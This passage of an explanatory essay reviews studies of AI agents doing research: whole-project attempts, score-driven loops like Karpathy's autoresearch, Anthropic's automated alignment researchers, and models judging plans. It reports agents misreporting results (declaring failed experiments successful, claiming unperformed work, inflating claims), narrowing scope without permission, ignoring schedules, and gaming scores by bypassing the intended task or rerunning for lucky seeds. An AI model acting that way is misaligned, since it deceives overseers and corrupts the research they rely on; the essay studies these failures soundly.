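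The correction also covers only one agent's choices. Brookings' *The train has left the station* warns of "collective p-hacking", in which hundreds of researchers use agents to study the same dataset and some of them find patterns in noise, even if each runs a single honest test. The correction also assumes that the researcher wrote her prompt without looking at the data and did not revise it afterwards. If she reads a disappointing report and asks for another version, her request becomes part of the search, and no one can reset her memory to find out what she would have asked after a better result.

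## Agents left to run whole research projects

In the data analyses, a person chose the question and could read the report before deciding what to do next. An agent that runs a whole project also picks the hypotheses, designs the tests, and decides whether a bad result comes from the code, the experiment or the idea. Two studies from 2026 followed agents through such projects and found opposite errors. In one, agents claimed successes they had not achieved. In the other, agents reported their results honestly but gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, then spent days polishing papers about what was left.

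### Four attempts at a machine-learning paper

In *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four ideas from first thought to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a folder of files. They proposed ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, judged the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote most of the code and drafted the text.

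Each idea combined two recent papers. In each of three fields, models ranked up to 15 ideas and kept the top three. Trehan and Chopra then chose four to pursue, after asking some of the original papers' authors about three of them.

One idea was to train a program to infer how an unfamiliar partner communicates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. The coding model had to fit everything into one file, and in both runs it wrote a simplified version of the program. It also kept installing outdated Hanabi software. When Trehan and Chopra told it to use a different version, it attributed the next error to the replacement and switched back.

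Another idea was a program that would learn how an uncertain environment behaves and plan by searching through possible futures. After an hour, training was less than 1% complete. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and replaced the search, which was the point of the idea, with a simpler standard method. It tested the result on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. The new program and the baseline both avoided nearly every hole, so the comparison could not show which was better. Claude Code also used only one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even a clear difference might have been luck.

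The third project was about Dreamer, a program that learns to predict what it will see and then practises inside its own predictions. The agents proposed scoring those predictions with a vision model instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. Claude Code rebuilt Dreamer in a different programming framework and made several mistakes. It gave the program dummy rewards of zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from, and one line of code blocked the learning signal from the new score. The rebuilt baseline performed 95% below published results. The agent still reported that the hypothesis was "successfully validated", because the new version matched the baseline.

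The only idea to reach publication was about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving answers its developers meant to block. The agents expected a jailbreak to produce inconsistent answers, so they planned to detect jailbreaks by sending each prompt several times and measuring how much the replies varied in meaning. When the first test failed, the revision agent changed the aim from building this detector to explaining why it doesn't work. According to the finished paper, the detector missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refused in much the same way each time.

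Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper along with 47 others from 254 valid submissions. One of the three AI reviewers gave it the top score of 6 and found no significant weaknesses. The other two AI reviewers and the human reviewer each gave it a 4, a borderline acceptance, and objected to its limited scope.

### Failed runs and untested ideas

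Trehan and Chopra count the other three projects as failures, but none of them properly tested its idea. The soil scientist would have recorded them as untested, as he planned to do with his own idea if the code did not work in time. The best evidence against the Dreamer idea came from an author on one of the original papers, who told Trehan and Chopra that it was one of the first things they had tried, and that such scoring can miss fine detail a program needs to control movement.

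Trehan and Chopra also ended most failed experiments themselves, so the revision agent, which could respond to a failure by changing the idea, changing the hypotheses or asking another model for advice, seldom ran. The study therefore can't show whether the agents would have dropped a hopeless idea on their own.

Even the successful project depended on people. Trehan and Chopra chose the jailbreak idea because agents seemed most likely to finish it. They noticed meaningless output that the evaluating agent had missed, and they worked with Claude Code to tone down the draft's claims.

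### Six ways the projects went wrong

Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures. The agents fell back on software and methods that were common in their training data, as they did with Hanabi. They drifted from the plan when it proved difficult, as they did with the planning program. They also lost track of earlier decisions. Claude Code set new values for an experiment even though the plan already specified them. It also wrote a paper that read like a list of experiments because it had forgotten why the project began.

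Two more failures involved judgment. The agents lacked the practical knowledge that published papers leave out, such as when a baseline is too weak to be a useful comparison. They also lacked what Trehan and Chopra call scientific taste, and so designed a test that both programs would pass.

The sixth failure, declaring success despite obvious failure, did the most harm because it hid the others. Claude Code wrote a report after each experiment, and the evaluating agent tended to read that report instead of the raw output. At the writing stage, Claude Code inflated the results further and described the work as "the first ever" of its kind. An overstatement could therefore grow at each step without any agent checking the data. If an agent has also replaced a difficult idea with an easier one, the final report may describe the difficult idea as a success even though nobody tried it.

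The evaluating agent caught some of this. It noticed that the planning program no longer matched its name, and it rated the Dreamer experiment as a poor implementation of the hypothesis. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from raw logs and original data, and that a separate step check the code before anything runs.

They also began giving each idea several hypotheses instead of one, so that a single failed experiment would not end the project. With only one hypothesis, even a minor coding error could lead the agents to revise the whole idea. Testing several makes agents less likely to wrongly drop a good idea, but it also gives a worthless idea more chances to pass by luck. Researchers therefore need to specify in the plan, before the experiments start, how many of the hypotheses must hold.

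The study is small and describes failures without counting them. It used models from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of the software mistakes.

### Six days for each question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, tested a newer model against a harder standard. In what they call a shadow evaluation, researchers give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

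Kirgis and colleagues took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect when the model had become much less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers, and use something specific to this kind of model.

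For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing credits, and full web access. It could also start other agents to help. The scaffold, an adapted version of OpenClaw, contained general guidance on research but no hints about either question.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the scaffold. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven coauthors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

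Both papers' authors still rejected the results. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, and both papers were longer than the conference allows.

However, both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents had started with sensible ideas, and the logs show how they then produced such weak papers.

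### Forty-two hours planned, five used

The personality agent planned to compare three methods during 42 hours of exploration. It quickly tried one, saw some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. The exploration ended after five hours.

The agent set out to show that changing a trait would also affect behaviour it had not trained directly. It dropped this idea after an early test found no effect, then spent much more computing time reproducing the negative result on larger models. Africa thought a major reason for the lack of effect was probably the small training sets, which larger models would not fix.

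The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. In the remaining time, it could have tried more than forty others at the same pace, or ten with four times as long for each. Instead, it argued that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist, and wrote a paper about the negative result.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so weak tests left them with their least interesting ones. Suppose an agent has three good ideas and tests them one by one, starting with the most ambitious, with a test that misses a real effect half the time. It will drop the most ambitious idea half the time and the two most ambitious a quarter of the time. Doubling the data would typically raise the chance of detecting each effect from 50% to 79%, so the agent would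 drop the most ambitious idea 21% of the time and the two most ambitious only 4% of the time.

The agents had enough budget to run larger tests. Both could check their budgets at any time, yet each finished with more than half of its model credits unspent. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of automated research systems, likewise concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

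It's less clear how many good ideas the agents wrongly dropped. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the TabPFN agent had rejected don't work. The agent was probably right to drop them, but it was wrong to conclude from a few failures that no signal inside the model could help. The personality project is a better candidate for a wrongly dropped idea, because Africa had a specific reason to distrust the test. Nobody has repeated that test with better data, so even this case is uncertain.

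### Ten rejections and ten revisions

A separate agent reviewed each draft using the NeurIPS form, and it could see only the finished paper. The main agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and its own reviewer recommended a "Weak Reject" every time.

Those reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found.

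| Project and flaw | Human expert's criticism | Agent's final review of its own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Personality: choice of traits | The five traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and unusually easy to separate |
| Personality: scoring by word lists | The measure was weak and possibly circular | It was unclear whether the word list measured wordiness or topic |
| TabPFN: claim that internal signals cannot help | A "huge leap" from a few failures | Six failed statistics do not prove that there is no advantage |
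| TabPFN: originality | The recommended method repeated earlier work | The result largely confirmed what people already expected |

The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This made the papers more accurate but less interesting, and contributed to the writing problem. The personality agent's reviewer complained of "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa observed during the project that the agent's hypotheses grew narrower and duller as it discarded earlier ones.

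One reason may be that the reviews listed fatal flaws beside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An agent that fixes nine minor problems can appear to have dealt with most of the criticism, even if the tenth problem is that the data can't answer the question.

The reviews were also too mild. A "Weak Reject" suggests that another revision might be enough, whereas scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 suggest starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher reviews might have made the agents change direction. They can't tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

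The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this review in their final reports, although the other tools were much more critical. Picking the most favourable of several reviews is much like specification search. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also warns against relying on this tool alone.

Newer models also review the same papers differently. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which Gemini 4 Argon and another model, Muse Wonder, each reviewed twice. Gemini gave an average score of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave 4.1. For one paper, one model recommended minor revision and the other recommended rejection or major revision.

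Both models scored the papers higher for correctness than for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. It would be useful to know this before running the experiment, because a prototype with a predictable result does little to show whether an idea deserves more work.

### Changing the experiment or changing the idea

Researchers can backtrack by a small step or a large one. If the soil scientist's program fails, he might return to an earlier version of the code and crop the photographs differently, or he might give up on photographs and look for another cheap sign of low carbon. Kirgis and colleagues found that their two agents often took small steps back by rerunning experiments or adding checks, but neither abandoned its whole approach and started again.

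The scaffold let the main agent restart by giving the original question to a new agent that had not seen the failed attempts. The main agent regularly started new agents for other tasks, but rarely to restart.

The instructions may have discouraged it. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that the project had failed, so a paper about a negative result was a reasonable way to finish. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a human researcher might have changed course much earlier, while there was still time to try something else.

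Some attempts to prevent the problem failed. After trial runs in which agents committed to an approach too early, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for 48 hours before writing. But another agent could waive this requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the main agents largely ignored their exploration schedules. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples, one of the faults it was supposed to fix.

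A stricter rule might work better if a separate program enforced it. For instance, after two rejections for the same basic flaw, the program could stop the main agent and give a new one the original question, a list of the failed approaches and the remaining budget, but not the draft. Neither study tested this. The program would also need to limit restarts, because an agent that keeps starting again will eventually find something that looks good by chance.

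Writing about a failure can be reasonable. The jailbreak and TabPFN projects each turned a method that didn't work into a paper about why. The jailbreak paper measured the failure on two sets of test prompts and two model families, offered an explanation, and limited its conclusion to one version of the method, but the TabPFN paper generalised from a few signals to all of them.

The two papers also faced different standards. A new conference for AI authors accepted one. An expert on the exact question graded the other, and might have rejected both. Conference decisions are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and found that it would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. Readers also usually can't learn about failed attempts from an acceptance, but Trehan and Chopra published theirs.

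### Honest papers and disputed causes

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the records of their model calls, and found no significant misrepresentation. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught every one because it had instructions to double-check such work. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, though seven of eleven coauthors had expected them to pick out favourable results.

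Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was a kind of cheating, because it let the agent finish without doing the difficult part. The paper defines cheating more narrowly, as deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported claim.

To see whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran tests that were too small, and it too contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. It had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It had used most of the budget before it began testing its chosen solution on a larger scale.

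The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. The paper describes the problem as a lack of creative problem solving. Some coauthors instead blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents got stuck on their first conclusions and could not use criticism. Others suggest short-sightedness, or an inability to see new uses for familiar tools.

If an agent is stuck because of what it has already concluded, a new agent without that history should do better, but if the model lacks creativity, the new agent will run out of ideas too. Researchers could test these explanations by restarting half of a set of failing projects with new agents and letting the other half continue.

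The evidence has other limits. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A software fault reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each time the agent lost some of its memory of the project. The team could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

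The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive pace. In an essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say their doubts could influence their work and that they would like people who disagree to join the core team for future tests.

### Replies and newer models

Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated research system called the AI Scientist, calls the study interesting but says its agents had too few guardrails. He thinks a stricter scaffold would easily have solved some of the problems. His comments appear in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. Kapoor replies that the team tried to give the agents a fair chance and extended their deadline. He adds that the study did not test research taste, because people had chosen the questions.

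*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, by Gusev and Bernal Neira, argues that a limit found in one model is evidence only about that model at that time. It also points to ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses the same Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments. ScientistTwo improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems, and nine human reviewers judged a sample of its papers to be as good as accepted conference papers. However, each of those problems came with an automatic score that showed whether a change had helped, and the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score.

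Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own groups of agents, mostly on newer models. They gave each group a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told the agents to keep making useful progress without stopping. The agents needed no help to produce results, but the researchers have hardly begun to decide which ones to trust. They have found no major scientific error in the results they have checked, and estimate that a full review would take them months.

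*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 936 agents shared their studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Maier concludes that agents check work reliably when they run the code, but produce few new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from a test by the research group Epoch AI.

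*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of complete projects. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. About half the projects were exploratory, such as finding where a method stops working. The scientists also set the conditions a good paper would have to meet, which the agents received before they started.

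Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Only 21 passed the integrity check. The most common problems in the rest were claims of work the agent had not done, descriptions of methods that did not match the code, and numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, passed on none.

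This doesn't necessarily conflict with the honesty that Kirgis and colleagues found in Opus 4.8, because the two studies measured different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate hiding or distortion in two papers, and had told the main agent to check its helpers' work. Lee and colleagues failed a paper if it broke any condition on a list. If failures were independent, an agent that met each of 20 such conditions 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 36% of its papers.

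GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best results, also graded the papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines misattributed numbers in the same papers, explains that the model graded each paper four times and combined the results. Repeating the grading reduces random errors, but it would not remove a bias toward its own work. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's lead over the older models is large, and false reports may be quickly becoming less common.

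Lee and colleagues also read the agents' records and found that agents checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little, and reduced a project's scope without permission. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it considered its paper complete. No paper met the scientists' conditions, so every agent that declared its work complete had stopped too soon.

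## Loops that keep or discard each change by a score

The agents that ran whole projects judged their own work too leniently and stopped too soon. They have less room to do this in research where a program can score every attempt. A fixed rule can then keep the attempts that improve the score and discard the rest, so nobody has to judge the work between attempts.

### Karpathy's overnight loop

The best-known example appeared in March 2026. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent the code for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight on a single graphics processor. A person writes the instructions in one file. A second file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must leave it alone. The agent may change anything in the third file, which holds the model and the training procedure. It then repeats these steps:

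1. Edit the training code.
2. Train a model for five minutes.
3. Score the model on text that it did not train on.
4. Keep the edit if the score is the best so far. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
5. Record the result and start again.

The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night, and makes them comparable whatever the agent has changed. Step 4 is a stopping rule like the soil scientist's, but it applies to one edit at a time.

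Fortune (2026) reports that critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were much less powerful than an agent. Hernandez, a researcher who tried a looser version of the approach, finds it impressive but closer to automated tuning than to autonomous discovery. He singles out one recorded improvement, a change of the random seed from 42 to 137.

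### How a useless change survives

A different seed gives the model different starting weights. There is no reason to expect 137 to be a better seed than 42 in general. But if an agent tries ten new seeds, there is a 10 in 11 chance that at least one scores better than the original, and the rule will keep that seed.

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, the developer Thomas (2026) suspected that his own gains might be luck of this kind, since the best was only 2%. He trained seven more models to find out. The starting weights affected the result quite a bit, but other randomness during training had very little effect.

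The loop can also keep edits by luck when they look more scientific than a new seed. Suppose every edit is useless and only chance separates the scores. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score. The second has to beat both earlier scores, so its chance is 1 in 3, and the third's is 1 in 4. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, add up these chances and find that the loop will keep an average of 2.9 of 25 useless edits, 4.2 of 99, and 6.5 of 1,000. If repeated runs of the same code have a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, the best score after 99 useless edits will look about 0.0025 better than the first.

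The AI Daily Brief reports that one of Karpathy's sessions kept 15 of 83 edits. By the same formula, if all 83 edits were useless, about four would be kept by luck, so luck alone is a poor explanation for 15. Some of the 15 may still have been kept by luck, and the log doesn't show which.

It would help to train the old and new versions five times each and keep an edit only if the average improves by at least 0.0013. A useless edit would then pass about 2% of the time, and one that really improves the score by 0.002 would pass about 87% of the time. Testing every edit this way would cut the night's work from 100 ideas to about 20. Letting the loop run as usual and repeating only the versions it kept would take fewer runs. For 15 edits and the starting code, that means 80 runs, or just under seven hours. In a later session of Karpathy's loop, seed 137 didn't help.

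Public contests have the same problem. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. A result must clear a statistical threshold so that nobody can win by picking a lucky seed.

### When luck makes a good change fail

Keeping a useless edit because of a lucky score also makes the loop more likely to discard good edits later, since they must beat that score. Suppose the current version's score is 0.0025 better than its true value, and the agent finds an edit that truly improves the code by 0.001. The loop will keep the edit only if the new version's score is lucky by at least 0.0015, which happens about 7% of the time. If the current version's score were accurate, the loop would keep the edit 84% of the time.

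In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) call this possible effect lock-in. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. They found signs of lock-in but could not isolate it as a cause. Drawing new test items each time did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

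Their evidence for false gains is stronger. When the loop scored changes on 16 test items, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to keep a bad one.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better results over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items meant that the reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A loop that shows a 5-point gain on such a test may therefore have made no real improvement.

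### Testing the winner on new data

Repeating a run averages out random variation in training, but every run still uses the same test text, so an edit may improve results only on that text. A test on held-out data, like the soil scientist's ten farms, avoids this problem. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts Karpathy's loop to economic forecasting and adds such a test.

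The task was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into one forecast of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of their predictions is known to be hard to beat. Three separate searches tried 661 programs in total on data up to 2016, and each search produced a program that beat the average. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and scored each winning program once on that data.

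| Search | Forecast error compared with the simple average, search data | Forecast error compared with the simple average, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

Run 3 looked better than Run 1 until the held-out test. An economist who had run only that third search and had not tested the result on later data would probably have kept a method that was worse than taking the average. The two successes are less certain than they look, because 36 quarters are too few to rule out luck and the model may have learned something about those years from its training data.

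Karpathy tested about 20 edits that the agent had found in two days by applying them together to a model with twice as many layers, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. The time needed to match GPT-2, an older language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is good evidence that the edits work together, though a few of them could be useless.

Many studies leave out such checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of AI systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. About 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% checked at least two repeats of the whole loop. Those figures rely partly on an AI assistant's reading of the papers, and they were lower, at 45% and 14%, in a random sample that people checked.

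### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic applied automatic scoring to a more open problem in April 2026. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will still have to supervise them. Researchers study a small version of this problem by using a weak model to train a strong one. The weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and researchers measure how much the strong model can learn from those labels.

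In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A method that brings the strong model to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A negative PGR means the strong model ended up worse than its teacher.

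Those are the study's two scores, although the accuracies in the example are invented. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

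The agents had far more working time than the two people, who would have spent only 140 hours between them at ten hours a day. But the agents also invented new methods, some from directions the researchers had expected to fail. A person choosing which ideas to test might have wrongly dropped those directions. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different ideas may partly replace research taste when each attempt is cheap and easy to score.

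A rule that discards every low-scoring change can also lose good ideas. An agent that reads the training records may find that a run failed because of one bad setting, correct it and try again, while an automatic search that uses only the score may abandon the approach. The habit of repair is justified here. The researchers saw this during development but did not test it at full scale.

The agents could submit any number of answers and see the score each time. The researchers concede that this made their held-out test part of the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

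Agents also sometimes raised the score by bypassing the weak teacher to find answers, instead of doing the intended task. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the results they caught, but the keep-or-discard rule would have kept them because the score had risen.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the strong model worse than its teacher on code.

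A trial on a much larger model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea and suspect that their simple way of querying the model caused the poor result, so the trial is only weak evidence that the method fails at that scale.

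Chen, Wen and Kirchner included stronger checks from the start in the August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten known faults in small models, such as deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training time.

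For each fault, the agents tried to raise a combined score from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing by ignoring the third benchmark.

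The researchers tested the results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study offered, though even these larger models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

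The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method won on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

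Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were reruns of the same method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

Noise could also hide harm. The study rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but ignored drops that chance could explain. On a test of following exact instructions, this allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered this score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The methods therefore probably did some damage overall, even though each one passed the check.

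In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The same kind of audit guided the search and produced the final score, so some of the 65% may be luck.

### Testing ideas in large batches

Autoresearch tries one edit at a time, but a laboratory with enough processors can test many ideas at once. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas in each round, a coding model turned each into a program, and the programs ran in parallel. After the first round, half the ideas were variations on ones that had beaten the baseline and half were new, and the share of variations grew in later rounds.

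Within ten rounds, the search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the same task, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a second task, the search cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas worked on other data or at larger scales.

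Their figures also show how easily such a system can drop an idea it has not properly tested. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote the code.

In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues trained the model that proposed ideas and gave it a reward of zero whenever the code for an idea failed. The average score improved, but the best score did not. Versions of the same two simple suggestions grew from 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start to 119 by the end. The model had learned to avoid failed programs, and ambitious ideas probably fail more often because they are harder to code.

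### What people still decided

People chose the problem in each of these projects, partly because it was easy to score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are less tidy. The loop cannot start without such a score, and nobody could write one for the open-ended questions that other agents worked on.

People also designed the scores, and small choices in that design made a large difference. In the August study, agents that optimised only one benchmark did not find methods that worked elsewhere. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in such research to shift from proposing ideas to designing tests that agents can optimise for without exploiting the tests' flaws.

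Whether people need to suggest directions is less clear. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a person played in the April study, but this overlooks the people who built the score and threw out the invalid results. Giving each agent a different vague suggestion to start from did help in that study, where agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. In August, however, 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas.

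The rule in autoresearch also never drops the project. It can discard a hundred edits in a night and start on the next hundred, even if the model is too small for anyone to learn anything useful from it. Someone has to read the log and decide that the question is no longer worth pursuing.

Shin's second run, the most successful of the three, shows why someone also has to decide what a gain means. He had asked for a better way to tune one particular forecasting method and told the agent not to combine it with others, but the same instructions encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. The agent gradually moved away from the method and built a different one, which beat every benchmark on the later data. The new method is worth further study for an economist who only wants good forecasts, but the run doesn't show whether the original method can be tuned. The score kept improving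 even after the agent had dropped that question.

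## Judging research proposals before any experiment is run

Somebody has to choose a project before an agent loop can start improving its score. A model that could recognise a poor idea from a written plan would save the most time at this stage, before anyone builds anything. Such advice matters less when a prototype takes an hour than it does for the growing backlog of hypotheses that need an animal study or a field season.

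### What a model's approval is worth

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can tell sound research plans from unsound ones. They call a plan sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true. They began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper separately for soundness. They kept papers on which confident reviewers largely agreed and left out those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results, and a second model checked the extracts against the paper. The benchmark has 641 sound plans and 458 unsound ones.

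Twelve models, the newest from early 2026, judged the plans. When asked simply to assess them, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound plans and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject any plan that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound plans and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

Suppose a researcher has 100 plans, of which ten are sound. The table shows what these average rates would mean for her.

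| Prompt and verdict | Number of plans | Share of them that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, model approves | 76 | 12% |
| Ordinary prompt, model rejects | 24 | 3% |
| Strict prompt, model approves | 22 | 17% |
| Strict prompt, model rejects | 78 | 8% |

An approval under the ordinary prompt raises the chance that a plan is sound only from 10% to 12%. A rejection is more useful, since it lowers the chance to 3%. The strict prompt produces three times as many rejections, but each one is much weaker evidence, and they include about six of her ten sound plans. So if she wants to know which prototypes to skip, she should probably use the ordinary prompt and take the model's rejections seriously.

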